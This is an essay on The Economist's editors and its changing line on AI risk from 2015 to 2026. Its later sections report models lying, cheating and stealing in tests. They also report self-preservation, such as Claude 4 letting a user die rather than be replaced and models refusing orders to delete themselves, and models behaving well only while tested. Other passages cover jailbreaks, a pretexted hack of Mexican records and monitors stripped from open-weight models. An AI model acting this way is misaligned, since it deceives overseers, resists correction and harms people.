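# The Economist on AI risk: its editors and its editorial line since 2015

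## Who decides what The Economist says about AI

The Economist is a London weekly of news and opinion with about 1.25 million subscribers. It calls itself a newspaper out of habit, though it has long looked like a magazine. James Wilson, a hatmaker from the Scottish town of Hawick, started it in 1843 to campaign against the Corn Laws, Britain's tariffs on imported grain. Its politics still stem from that campaign. It favours free trade and individual freedom, and it is wary of governments that meddle in markets. According to a 2018 version of The Economist's *About us*, a state needs "an excellent reason" to strip people of their wealth or power.

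Artificial intelligence (AI) makes that rule harder to follow. Some people who build AI systems warn that AI could help terrorists, destroy office jobs faster than workers can find new ones, or escape human control. Many of the proposed remedies would give governments more power over private companies. Almost none of the paper's articles carry a name, so anyone who wants to know where it stands must first work out whose opinion is in print.

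### How a leader comes about

Leaders are the unsigned editorials in which the paper states its own view. The Economist's account of its editorial practices, archived in October 2021, says journalists debate them at weekly meetings open to all editorial staff. The Independent's *So what's the secret of 'The Economist'?* described earlier Monday-morning gatherings in the office of Bill Emmott, who edited the paper from 1993 to 2006, at which "the loudest sound is laughter". Patrick Foulis, then the business affairs editor, said in an interview with the investment firm William Blair that the edition goes to print on Thursday night. If the meeting is still held on Mondays, a leader on a new AI model has about four days between debate and print.

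Several journalists may work on one article, and editors rewrite some articles heavily, which is why the 2021 account credits much of the paper to a "hive mind". A research department then checks every piece against original sources. The editor in charge of the article settles any remaining queries.

It is less clear who settles a dispute over opinion. The 2021 account mentions no vote on leaders and does not specify who proposes them or who has the last word. It quotes Geoffrey Crowther, editor from 1938 to 1956, who said that anonymity made the editor "not the master but the servant of something far greater than himself". Recent reporting suggests that the editor has more control than this implies. Max Tani reported in *Storied, faceless, and stubbornly profitable* (2026), an article for the news site Semafor, that Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief since 2015, has tried to steer the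 paper away from the political left. An editor who can do that can presumably overrule a meeting, though no published rule says so. The paper's own account clearly reserves only one power to the editor-in-chief, which is to set the rules on conflicts of interest and keep the register of journalists' holdings, directorships and freelance work.

### What counts as the paper's view

The different kinds of article in The Economist deserve different weight as evidence of its line on AI. A leader counts most, because only leaders exist to commit the paper to a position. A briefing, the long unsigned report that often accompanies a leader, explains a subject in more detail and may leave room for doubts dismissed in the leader. Columns such as Schumpeter, on business, and Buttonwood, on financial markets, are also unsigned, but each has its own voice and may depart from the leaders. Special reports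 appear every month or so and almost always have a single author, whom the paper names once, in the introduction to the opening article. Outsiders write and sign guest essays and speak for themselves, so an AI executive's essay in The Economist is evidence only of what the editors thought worth printing.

The Economist's single voice hides disagreement among its journalists. In 2018 its *About us* page acknowledged that they "can and do disagree with each other" on its blogs, where they signed with initials so that readers could tell them apart. The 2021 version dropped the passage. By then its journalists had better outlets for their disagreements in audio and video, where the paper identifies them. Andreas Kluth, who was writing for the paper in 2008, anticipated this in *Why The Economist has no bylines* (Kluth, 2008). He recalled experimenting with podcasts in 2006 and remarked that there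 was "absolutely nothing anonymous about them".

Video has since made The Economist's editors much more visible. In October 2025 the company launched Insider, a series in which its editors discuss the news and question guests (Tobitt, 2026, *Economist president Luke Bradley-Jones to become group CEO*). Tani reported that the company spent millions of pounds on the series and built a television-quality studio. Managers first meant to sell Insider as a premium extra, but decided that too few people would pay for it and included it in the ordinary subscription. Tani described the project as their answer to the growing appeal of influencers. A spokesperson presented the series as a showcase for "human intelligence" at a time when AI is everywhere.

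Podcasts and Insider are the best evidence of what individual editors think about AI, but a remark on air represents only the speaker's view. Questions to guests can't be taken as anyone's view, because interviewers often put forward arguments they do not hold.

### Zanny Minton Beddoes

Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief, trained and first worked as an economist. She took a master's degree in public administration at Harvard in 1992, advised Poland's finance minister and spent two years at the International Monetary Fund. She joined The Economist in 1994 to cover emerging markets and later became economics editor, then business affairs editor. In January 2015 the company named her its 17th editor, according to Poynter's *Zanny Minton Beddoes named editor of The Economist*. She is the first woman in the post.

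Her general statements on AI are so balanced that they are bland. In Harvard Kennedy School's *Zanny Minton Beddoes MPA 1992 will deliver 2026 HKS graduation address*, she listed AI among the forces remaking the world and called the times "head-spinning", with "much promise but also considerable risks". Her questions are more revealing. In January 2026, at the annual meeting in Davos, she chaired a session on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task. Her guests were Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. The session was a sequel to a conversation in Paris a year earlier, and she likened the two men to the Beatles and the Rolling Stones.

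According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, she started with how soon AGI would come and which companies were ahead. She was sceptical about the first danger she discussed at length, unemployment. Amodei had predicted that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go within one to five years. She replied that there had been no "discernible impact on the labour market" so far, and that the studies she had seen, including some her paper had written about, attributed the rise in American unemployment to over-hiring after the pandemic. She asked Hassabis whether new jobs would appear, as economists have always argued.

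She then turned to politics, comparing AI with the globalisation of the 1990s, when governments did too little for people who lost their jobs and a public backlash followed. She asked whether the same anger might drive governments to do what the two men would consider "stupid things". The worry is characteristic of a free-trade paper, since part of the harm she had in mind would come from bad policy. On China, she observed drily that America was racing ahead as fast as it could while selling chips to its rival, and she pressed Amodei on the administration's reasoning that sales would tie China to American suppliers. When he said he wished for a slower timetable, she cut in, "Well, you could just slow down." He answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement to slow down together would be very hard to enforce.

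She raised the possibility of an all-powerful, malign AI only towards the end, describing it as a worry of "doomers". She noted that models had proved capable of deception over the past year and asked whether that called for more concern. The order of her questions, with jobs and trade ahead of loss of control, reflects an economist's priorities, but a half-hour panel at another organisation's event is too little evidence to conclude much more. She has also faced hostility from the industry. Hindustan Times' *Who is Zanny Minton Beddoes?* (2026) reported that Elon Musk called her a "traitor to the West" days after she interviewed him in July 2026.

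### The journalists who cover AI

No single desk is responsible for AI coverage. Alok Jha, the science and technology editor, is the specialist heard most often. He worked for the *Guardian* and the broadcaster ITN before joining, and his subjects range from cosmology to stem cells, according to SXSW London's *Alok Jha*. Alex Hern, the paper's AI writer, also came from the *Guardian*. The Economist Foundation's *Meet the team*, an undated page, lists Henry Tricks as US technology editor and Robert Guest as deputy editor.

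Jha also hosts Babbage, the weekly science and technology podcast, which Kenneth Cukier, the deputy executive editor, presented before him. The programme mostly explains its subjects. In 2024, for example, Jha devoted a series of episodes to the science behind modern AI. Babbage is therefore a better guide to which dangers the paper's specialists find technically plausible than to what the paper wants governments to do about them.

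Tom Standage has the longest background in technology of the senior editors. He has an Oxford degree in engineering and computer science, wrote a history of the telegraph, and has been science correspondent, technology editor, business editor and business affairs editor. The Online News Association's page *Tom Standage*, last updated in January 2019, lists him as deputy editor in charge of digital strategy.

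Many AI stories belong to other sections, and several of those got new editors in 2026. Adam Roberts became foreign editor in February, and his responsibilities include the China pages (Roush 2026, *The Economist taps Roberts as foreign editor*). Mark Johnson, deputy editor of the Asia and China sections and a former Beijing correspondent, became Americas editor in November (Roush 2026, *Johnson named Americas editor at The Economist*). The defence editor covers military uses of AI. Shashank Joshi held that post until he became Washington bureau chief this year, and the paper hired Alex Turner, a British Army officer of more than 25 years' service, to replace him from September (Roush 2026, *The Economist hires Turner as defense editor*). It is harder to establish who now edits the business and China sections, where much of the reporting on AI companies and chips appears.

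### Owners, trustees and the succession

The owners have little say in this, by design. The company's articles of association forbid any person or firm to own more than 50% of the shares or cast more than 20% of the votes at a general meeting. Exor, the holding company of Italy's Agnelli family, has the largest stake, about 43.4%, most of which it bought from the publisher Pearson in 2015. But its class of shares lets it appoint only six of up to 13 directors. Holders of another class, including old shareholding families and some staff, may appoint the other seven.

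The trustees sit above both groups. They must approve the appointment of the editor and the company's chairman, and nobody can transfer either special class of share without their consent. Their own shares pay no dividend and carry no ordinary vote. There are four trustees, according to Scottish Financial Review's *Canadian billionaire buys 27% stake in The Economist* (2026).

The arrangement was tested in 2025, when Lynn Forester de Rothschild put her family's 26.9% stake up for sale. She had argued for higher profit margins and bigger dividends and had lost, a person familiar with the process told Tani. If she could not raise the dividend with more than a quarter of the company, she was unlikely to be able to dictate a leader on AI. The buyer was Stephen Smith, a Canadian billionaire who made his fortune in mortgage lending. A spokesperson for his firm promised "full support" for the paper's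 editorial independence, as Axios reported in *Rothschild family sells 27% stake in The Economist to Canadian billionaire* (2026). The two sides agreed the sale in March 2026 and completed it on April 23rd, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, which advised Smith.

The board has had closer ties to the AI industry than the shareholders have. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, a data-analysis company, became a director in 2016 and had left by October 2021. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, joined in 2019 and was still a director while running Inflection, another AI company, according to the World Economic Forum's *Mustafa Suleyman*. It is unclear whether he is still on the board. Directors manage the business and help choose the paper's editor. They do not edit articles, and there is no evidence that either man influenced one.

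That power mattered in the autumn of 2025. Editors of The Economist usually serve about ten years, and Minton Beddoes had passed that mark in February. Tani reported that after the Rothschild sale became public in October, the board asked her to stay for another two years. Foulis, by then foreign editor and seen by many colleagues as the heir apparent, resigned. He complained that there was no clear succession plan, according to the newsletter Breaker, as relayed by Roush (2025) in *Heir apparent at The Economist resigns*. Two people close to the matter told Tani that his promotion had never been close to settled, and that Minton Beddoes had always meant to offer the trustees several candidates.

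Tani's sources named four likely contenders: John Prideaux, Adam Roberts, Andrew Palmer and Charlotte Howard. Tani thought Howard might be the most likely, because the business increasingly depends on American readers and advertisers. Roberts already had Foulis's old job. Roush (2026) reported in *The Economist names Howard its US editor* that Howard and Prideaux in effect swapped jobs in June. She took over the American coverage he had run for a decade, and he became executive editor. By early December 2026 the company had not announced a successor. If Minton Beddoes serves out her extension, she will oversee the paper's editorials on AI until about the end of 2027.

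Her political steering has caused some friction in the newsroom. Tani reported that she has told meetings that Republican readers in America might tune out if the paper seemed too liberal or too hostile to Donald Trump, and that some staff objected to a piece praising the style of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, after his assassination in 2025. Tani did not link these complaints to the coverage of AI. A link is conceivable, since chip sales and AI regulation are policy matters for Trump's administration, but so far this is only conjecture.

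## From automation to the pause letter, 2015 to 2023

In May 2015, four months after naming Zanny Minton Beddoes as editor, The Economist put artificial intelligence on its cover. The leader, *The dawn of artificial intelligence* (2015), opened with warnings from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had said that full AI could end the human race, Elon Musk, who feared that it might be the biggest existential threat humanity faces, and Bill Gates, the founder of Microsoft, who urged people to beware of it. The paper granted that these men were "hardly Luddites" and that dismissing such fears as science fiction looked like self-deception. It wrote that the question "is how to worry wisely", and its answer was, in effect, to worry about other things first.

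### Armies, markets and off-switches

Deep learning, a technique in which layered networks of simulated neurons find patterns in large amounts of data, had made computers good at particular tasks. A Facebook program, for example, recognised individual faces 97% of the time. But each skill was narrow. The systems worked by brute calculation and had no autonomy, interests or desires, and nobody understood minds well enough to build one. The paper therefore argued that machines with superhuman intelligence and aims that conflict with ours were a very long way off, and perhaps impossible. It also doubted that there was much of a business case for them, since drivers might like a car that drives better than they do, but not one that chooses where to go.

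The Economist worried more about two nearer dangers. Governments could use AI to monitor billions of conversations and pick any citizen out of a crowd, which the paper considered a grave threat to liberty. It also thought AI would probably put many white-collar workers out of their jobs, even if the wealth it produced paid for new ones elsewhere.

Even so, The Economist thought that societies should plan for full AI and that doing so was easier than it sounds. It argued that people already live alongside autonomous entities with superhuman abilities and interests of their own, namely government bureaucracies, markets and armies. All of them can do great harm, and laws and institutions keep them more or less in check. By the same logic, outsiders should be able to scrutinise AI systems. The systems should also have an off-switch, since designers cannot foresee every situation. The Economist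 did not expect these measures to compromise progress.

The comparison is ingenious but shaky, because armies and bureaucracies consist of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or resign, and who think no faster than their overseers. A blogger who excerpted the leader in *AI Is Already Powerful Enough To Make A Dramatic Difference* also doubted that the analogy was perfect, because those institutions are sometimes uncontrollable. The writer Calum Chace was harsher in *The Economist's curious articles on artificial intelligence*, a post on his website, where he wrote "Must try harder" and called the claim that planning would be easy "outlandish".

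Chace also attacked the accompanying briefing, *Rise of the machines*, subtitled "Artificial intelligence scares people—excessively so". The briefing accepted that a brain is a machine made of ordinary atoms, so building an artificial one is possible in principle. But it argued that people who feared the programs of 2015 had misunderstood them, because a program that sorts images has no goals and is no more self-aware than a spreadsheet. Researchers could even fool such programs into confidently identifying objects in pictures that look like television static to a person. The briefing ended by advising readers to ignore the threat of a computer takeover for now and check that computers were not about to take their jobs, whereas the leader had at least told societies to plan. Chace praised the briefing's explanation of deep learning, but thought the lack of will or awareness in today's computers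 was a poor reason not to worry about superintelligence.

### The machinery question returns

The Economist returned to the subject at greater length with a special report on AI in its issue of June 25th 2016. Tom Standage probably wrote it: *Tom Standage on Sounds Robotic* (2019), a podcast page from the Center for Global Development, a think-tank, credits him with a special report on AI but gives no year. The blog post *artificial intelligence and our future* (2016) lists the report's six chapters. Titles such as "Automation and anxiety" and "Re-educating Rita" suggest an emphasis on automation and education.

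The Economist's accompanying leader, *March of the machines* (2016), began with two-century-old warnings from experts that machinery might "render the population redundant". Commentators in the age of steam called this the "machinery question", and the paper thought history had mostly answered it. Technology had ended up creating more jobs than it destroyed, because automating one task raised demand for people to do related tasks that machines could not.

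In his summary of the special report, the technology and innovation blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2016) explained that cash machines made bank branches cheaper to open, and that the number of American bank tellers rose from 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010. The report also drew on the economist James Bessen's work on weaving. The labour needed for a yard of coarse cloth fell by 98% in 19th-century America, but cloth became so much cheaper, and people bought so much more of it, that the number of weavers quadrupled between 1830 and 1900.

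The paper found history only partly reassuring. Industrialisation brought growth, but wages took decades to reflect it, and governments took a century to respond with new schools and welfare systems. The paper thought change would probably come faster this time. *March of the machines* therefore called for lifelong training, benefits that follow workers from job to job, and something like Denmark's "flexicurity", which lets firms fire people easily while the state supports them as they retrain. It rejected a universal basic income unless strong evidence emerged that AI, unlike earlier technologies, was eroding the demand for labour. One much-cited study suggested that automation could threaten up to 47% of American jobs in the next decade or two. Other estimates put the losses below 10%, and the paper leaned towards these.

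*March of the machines* gave one paragraph to loss of control. It called a rogue AI "the most alarming scenario", but set it aside as distant and uncertain because existing systems could do only very specific tasks. It cited Andrew Ng, an AI researcher then at the Chinese search company Baidu, who likened such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has landed there. It then turned to jobs, which it called the more pressing part of the question.

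*Frankenstein's paperclips* (2016), a chapter of the special report, gave the danger more room. It set out the best-known thought experiment of Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, in which an AI tries to collect as many paperclips as possible. It improves itself to get more, resists every attempt to divert it, and ends by turning the Earth into paperclip factories. Bostrom's point was that an AI with a badly chosen goal and enough ability can be dangerous without hatred or any other human motive. This partly answers the 2015 briefing, which had cited software's lack of desires as reassurance. It also makes an off-switch less reliable, because a machine bent on its goal has a reason to stop people from using the switch. DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, had just published a paper on off-switches with Bostrom's institute, so at least some researchers thought the problem needed work.

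The chapter's subtitle nevertheless reflected the developers' view: *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control*. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind blamed much of the alarm on people who do not work "at the coal face". He considered the paperclip story unrealistic, though he agreed that researchers should study how to give AI the right goals and keep them stable. Experts who met in 2009 had likewise concluded that AI safety needed research but was not an immediate concern. The rest of the chapter dealt with facial recognition, the decisions of self-driving cars and military robots. Hassabis and Ng knew the technology far better than most of its critics, but they also ran laboratories and had good reason to calm people down, so their confidence is weaker evidence than the subtitle implies.

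### The contest over chips

In its coverage of China, the paper treated AI as a prize. In March 2018, according to a summary of *The battle for digital supremacy* (2018), it repeated a warning from Eric Schmidt, a former chairman of Google's parent company, that China would overtake America in AI by 2025. That month Donald Trump blocked a takeover of Qualcomm, an American chip company, by its rival Broadcom. The Economist gave its view of America's worry about Chinese technology in the subtitle of a briefing, *The challenger* (2018): "It has a point. It doesn't have an answer."

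The paper gave its answer that December in *Superpowers and technology* (2018), a leader headed "Chip wars". It accepted that America had legitimate fears about depending on Chinese chips and about Chinese hacking. China spent more on importing semiconductors than on oil, and none of the 15 biggest chip firms was Chinese, so America had enormous leverage. Earlier that year an American export ban had nearly bankrupted ZTE, a Chinese telecoms firm, within days.

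What the paper feared was the effect of using that leverage. The ZTE affair had given China a powerful reason to make its own chips. When Barack Obama's administration stopped Intel from selling some of its best chips to China in 2015, the Chinese supercomputing industry simply developed faster. Nor could America easily bring the industry home. One American firm had 16,000 suppliers, more than half of them abroad, and Qualcomm made two-thirds of its sales in China. The paper advised America to do the following:

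- work with allies against forced technology transfer and theft, through the World Trade Organisation, and screen Chinese investments where security justified it;
- fund more research at home and welcome more foreign talent;
- prepare for a world full of powerful Chinese chips, with proper security tests and tighter rules on data.

The list did not include wider export bans. The leader mentions AI only twice, as one of the technologies at stake and as a use for specialised chips. At that point, the paper's arguments for or against controls had nothing to do with AI safety.

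By early 2021 the paper was more worried about how concentrated chipmaking had become. *The struggle over chips enters a new phase* compared the technology parks of Taiwan and South Korea to the Strait of Hormuz, which had been the world's main choke-point for oil.

On October 7th 2022, Joe Biden's administration announced the broadest export controls in decades. Sellers now needed the American government's permission to supply China with advanced AI chips that relied on American technology, the software to design them or the machines to make them. The paper's news report, *No more Mr Nice Guy* (2022), doubted how well the controls would work. A lawyer questioned whether they were legal. The officials enforcing them had far more work but no more money, and China imported $400bn-worth of chips a year, a lot of business for sellers to give up. Greg Allen, a former defence official, said America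 now wanted to put China's high-end chip designers out of business, not just stay ahead. *China's next chapter*, apparently the cover leader that week, called the policy an open attempt to "cripple the Chinese tech industry".

The paper's dislike of this approach was plainest in January 2023. In a leader reprinted as *Zero sum* (2023), it accused America of leading "a dangerous global slide towards subsidies, export controls and protectionism". In a note on that week's cover, The Economist (2023) linked the argument to its free-trade origins and complained of $465bn in American subsidies for green energy, electric cars and semiconductors. A companion article put the cost of duplicating the world's investments in chips, clean energy and batteries at 3.2% to 4.8% of global GDP. Econlib, a free-market economics site, quoted the figure with approval and called such policies worse than zero-sum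 because they leave the world poorer overall.

The controls would hurt allies as well. America had persuaded the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt similar ones, at a cost to ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking equipment, and to several Japanese firms. South Korea, which sold about half its exported memory chips to China, had a year's reprieve. The paper noted in *America's commercial sanctions on China could get much worse* that South Korean companies risked punishment from America if they disobeyed and from China if they complied. This harm is serious, but the paper had conceded in 2018 that American pressure could slow China down, and its case that controls are harmful is much stronger than its case that they would not give America more time.

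### A reply to the pause letter

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and 100m people used it within two months. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Reason (2023) reported that Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and hundreds of others in technology signed it.

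The Economist replied on April 22nd with a leader whose headline reused its phrase from 2015, *How to worry wisely about artificial intelligence* (2023). It no longer claimed that machines could do only narrow tasks. It wrote that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could learn from the whole internet because they did not need people to label their training data. As the models grew, they had surprised their creators with new abilities, from solving logic puzzles to writing code.

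On extinction, the paper cited a 2022 survey of more than 700 AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. Some 48% saw at least a 10% chance that AI's effect would be "extremely bad (eg, human extinction)". A quarter put the risk at zero, and the median answer was 5%. That median sounds more reassuring than it should, because it would have doubled if a few more respondents in every hundred had answered 10% or above.

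The paper wrote that such scenarios "should not be dismissed" but gave reasons for discounting them. It said the scenarios involved a lot of guesswork and a leap from existing technology, and that many assumed a rogue AI would have all the energy, money and computing power it wanted, when people could deny it all three. It also argued that experts tend to overstate the risks in their own field, and that Musk was launching an AI company and would gain if his rivals stopped work. The paper concluded that a pause would be an over-reaction and unenforceable anyway.

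The claim about experts rested on a study by Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues, which The Economist described in a longer article in the same issue. The study compared AI experts with "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive, at 3.9%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Two plausible explanations for the gap are that people who already think AI matters enormously are more likely to study it, and that experts are less careful with small probabilities. These don't settle which group is right, and superforecasters' good records on elections and wars are weak evidence that they can predict an event with no precedent.

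This also reversed the paper's approach in 2016, when it had treated the calm of people who build AI as a reason not to worry. Now that many of them were worried, it treated their expertise as a source of bias. It may have been right both times, but each time its argument led to the conclusion it already favoured.

The longer article, by The Economist's science writers, was gloomier than the leader. It explained how companies tried to make models safe and where each method fell short. OpenAI had people rate its model's answers and adjusted the model accordingly, but people disagree about what is appropriate. It also asked an outside group to attack GPT-4 before release, yet users still found ways around the safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, a former OpenAI board member, thought models might one day learn to recognise tests and behave well only during them. A second AI could check the first against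 a written list of principles, but someone would have to write the list. Nobody could yet look inside a large model and explain its answers. The article also included a more comforting argument from the economist Matt Clancy, that an AI could not improve itself explosively until it had automated all of AI research, because even a small remaining share of human work would slow it down.

On regulation the leader was bolder than anything the paper had proposed in 2015. AI needed rules "for more mundane reasons than saving humanity", chiefly bias, privacy and intellectual property. The paper compared the approaches on offer:

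| Approach | What it involved | The paper's view |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, and largely America | Existing rules applied to AI, with no new regulator in Britain | Unlikely to be enough |
| European Union | Stricter monitoring and disclosure for riskier uses, a few outright bans, fines | Closest to the mark, but its risk categories were "overwrought" |
| Treating AI like medicines | A dedicated regulator, strict tests and approval before release | Perhaps later, if needed |
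| China | Registration and a security review before release | Perhaps more about politics than safety |

The Economist wanted the European approach, but with broader principles instead of detailed categories. It said companies should have to disclose how they train, run and monitor their systems, and accept inspections. It suggested that governments might also create a body modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, to watch for existential risk and study safety, because companies lack the incentive to do enough themselves. These were considerable demands from a paper so wary of the state, but it justified them on ordinary economic grounds, arguing that cars, planes and medicines have safety rules and that AI looked at least as important.

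Others wanted governments to do much more, or much less. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had argued in the *Guardian* that month that governments must step in if the big technology firms refuse to see the risks, according to CHAI's *AI has much to offer humanity* (2023). Reason, a libertarian magazine, placed the letter's fears in a long line of failed prophecies, including a forecast that 75% of animal species would be extinct by 2000. The Economist's own writers were closer to the sceptics than its regulatory proposals suggest. According to Wladawsky-Berger, Ludwig Siegele, working with Oliver Morton, wrote in an essay in the same issue that it was hard to imagine language models replacing humanity. They compared the technology to things that had changed the world without ending it: the web browser, the printing press and Freud's theories.

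Between 2015 and 2023 The Economist changed its position most on what governments should do now. Its view of catastrophe changed less, from a remote prospect that societies should plan for to a possibility too speculative to justify heavy regulation. But in its 2023 leader it said governments could consider treaties like those on nuclear weapons should "plausible evidence emerge of existential risk". In 2016 it had set a similar condition for a basic income, but economists could at least check that one by looking for falling demand for labour in wage and employment figures. The paper named no such measure for extinction, and did not explain why the survey in which nearly half the researchers saw at least a one-in-ten chance of disaster did not count as plausible evidence.

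## From racing labs to government control of models, January 2025 to early July 2026

The Economist put superintelligence, meaning AI so clever that no human can understand it, on the cover of its July 26th 2025 issue, two years after calling a pause in AI development an over-reaction. By then governments were more interested in winning a race than in discussing its dangers. In February J.D. Vance, America's vice-president, had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, had recently matched America's leading models at a fraction of the cost.

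### Why the labs press on

The paper published its briefing on the risks, *Artificially incautious*, on July 24th 2025, with the subtitle "AI labs' all-or-nothing race leaves no time to fuss about safety". It began by noting that some of the people building AI were frightened of it but were speeding up anyway. Elon Musk launched his own model, Grok, within months of signing the pause letter. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found modern AI, put the chance of human extinction at 10-20%. The paper attributed the acceleration to competition. Each lab believed that its rivals would carry on if it slowed down, and that whoever reached superintelligence first would collect most of the benefits. Governments thought the same way about one another.

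Everyone would be safer if all the labs slowed down, but no lab gains by going first. The usual remedy for this familiar economic problem is a rule that binds everybody, but The Economist did not propose one. Its briefing ended with sceptics wondering whether the labs were doing enough and cynics assuming that commerce would stop them from doing so.

The Economist took its list of dangers from a paper Google DeepMind had published in April. People could misuse an AI to do deliberate harm. An AI could be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its makers do not share. It could make mistakes because the world is too complicated for it. Several systems could also do damage together with no single person or model at fault. Biological weapons worried the labs most. A chatbot might explain how to build a nuclear bomb but cannot supply the plutonium, whereas anyone can order modified DNA by post.

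A study by the Forecasting Research Institute undercut an argument The Economist had relied on in 2023, when it contrasted the calm of superforecasters with the fears of AI experts. The institute had asked biologists and professional forecasters when an AI would perform as well as a top team of virologists. The median biologist said 2030 and the median forecaster said 2034. The researchers then tested o3, an existing OpenAI model, and found it already performed at that level. The median forecaster was off by almost a decade, and the median biologist by four years less. Predicting what a model can do is different from predicting extinction, but the result gives little reason to trust generalists over experts.

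In 2015 the paper had taken comfort from software's lack of desires. Now it reported that, in carefully designed tests, the strongest models would lie, cheat and steal to reach their goals. In one test, Anthropic's Claude 4 sometimes let a user die when the alternative was being replaced by an evil version of itself. The paper added that testers usually have to provoke such behaviour, and that the British government's AI Security Institute had criticised Anthropic for reading too much into the result.

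None of the remedies was completely reliable. Skilled users kept getting past models' trained refusals within days of a release. Some labs therefore added a second AI to monitor conversations and block risky ones. That works only while the lab runs the model itself, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the monitor. To guard against misalignment, researchers were trying to trace what happens inside a network and to make a model's written reasoning reflect what actually drives its actions. All these safeguards cost money or reduce speed, so a lab that adopts one may lose to a competitor that doesn't.

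### Boom or business as usual

The leader in the same issue was about economics. According to Wladawsky-Berger, who quoted it at length, it argued that the tech bosses' claims deserved serious thought even if readers did not put "high odds" on the bosses being right. The writer of the editor's newsletter, *The economics of superintelligence*, presumably Minton Beddoes, had come away from conversations with AI's leading figures "both excited and alarmed", and was struck by how "privately nervous" many of them were. The writer still concluded that superintelligence should "provoke wonder".

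A second briefing, *Eureka all day long*, examined Silicon Valley's forecast that AI could raise economic growth to 20-30% a year or more. If that happened, nobody would pay a person more than it costs to have an AI do the same job, and this cap on wages would fall as the technology improved. In the extreme case, all income would go to the owners of capital. Tyler Cowen, an economist who is mostly bullish about AI, expected change to come more slowly than the technology allows. Investors were not betting on explosive growth either, though the paper observed that forecasts of AI's abilities had been too cautious for most of a decade.

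Later in 2025, The Economist's *What if Artificial Intelligence Is Just a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025), which the Sydney Morning Herald reprinted on December 1st, presented the much calmer view of two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to spread gradually, like earlier technologies, and regard it as neither a saviour nor an existential threat. If they are right, companies and lawmakers have years to adapt, and winning the race matters less than the labs suppose. The Economist's leader-writers rejected this view within months.

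### The row with the Pentagon

At Davos in January 2026, Minton Beddoes asked Amodei and Hassabis whether humanity would get through AI's adolescence "without destroying ourselves". According to the World Economic Forum, Amodei replied that people could deal with the risk if they worked together. Within weeks, he was in conflict with the US government.

The Pentagon had a $200m contract with Anthropic and wanted to use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On February 27th Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, said he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously kept for foreign firms.

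The Economist's briefing on the row, *Accelerate like hell* (2026), took its title from Hegseth's plans for AI in the armed forces and was subtitled "An AI disaster is getting ever closer". In July 2025 much of the paper's evidence had come from laboratory tests, but now it could report actual harm. Claude had helped hackers steal the Mexican government's records on taxpayers, voters and civil servants after they told it that it was taking part in a legitimate security exercise. Researchers had shown that AI could redesign the gene for a toxin like ricin so that the checks run by DNA manufacturers would miss it. Anthropic admitted that it relied so heavily on its own models to build new ones that it might not notice if they began to drift from their instructions.

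Meanwhile the pressure to be careful was easing. Anthropic had just weakened its promise not to release dangerous models, and now promised only not to be the first to sell them. The international "Safety" summit that Britain launched in 2023 had been renamed an "Impact" summit when it met in Delhi in February.

That week's leader in The Economist, *The squabble between America's government and Anthropic*, declared that AI is "not a normal technology" and condemned America's "rash embrace of risk". It argued that punishing a firm for raising concerns would encourage a race to the bottom. OpenAI had already signed a deal closer to what the Pentagon wanted. The paper had little hope of an agreement between America and China, and suggested that the best outcome might be a small disaster that frightened both into taking precautions, closer to the accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear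 plant, than to Chernobyl.

The leader is more alarming than the briefing behind it. In the briefing, The Economist wrote that models ordered to delete themselves sometimes explain that the order is probably a test. In the leader, it added that they refuse to obey. It also reported in the briefing that the toxin researchers had proposed a fix and that Anthropic, in its own study, had put the risk of sabotage by its models very low, though others disagreed. The leader omits both the fix and Anthropic's estimate.

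It does disclose that Anthropic sponsors Insider. The briefing does not, even though it describes an invitation to interview Amodei for the programme. There is no evidence that the sponsorship affected the leader, which also criticised Anthropic for weakening its safety rules. But the paper should have disclosed the sponsorship in both articles.

The interview was due to take place at Anthropic's offices on March 4th. Shortly beforehand, someone leaked a memo in which Amodei blamed the row on his failure to give Trump "dictator-style praise", and The Economist went to press without the interview. Minton Beddoes interviewed Amodei soon afterwards, for more than an hour, and NDTV reported on the conversation on March 6th. The Economist's written account, *An interview with Dario Amodei* (2026), is mostly about the row, and the only question it includes is whether he would apologise to Trump.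 He said he had apologised to the people he was talking to.

Amodei thought AI too powerful for either companies or governments to control fully. He wanted Congress to "step up" and pass laws for safer AI, and hoped the row would start a wider debate about speed and safety. He also argued that companies with higher standards attract others to follow them. That week's leader suggested otherwise, since OpenAI had taken a deal while Anthropic was being punished, although Amodei now thought OpenAI might have improved its terms. He said that no technology this powerful arrives this fast without some event that makes people realise how different it is.

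### After Mythos

His own company, Anthropic, supplied such an event a month later. On April 7th it announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that it could threaten banks and hospitals in the wrong hands. Anthropic gave access only to around 50 big firms so that they could strengthen their defences. The Economist's leader of April 16th, *America wakes up to AI's dangerous power* (2026), called this decision wise and said that laissez-faire was "no longer politically tenable or strategically wise".

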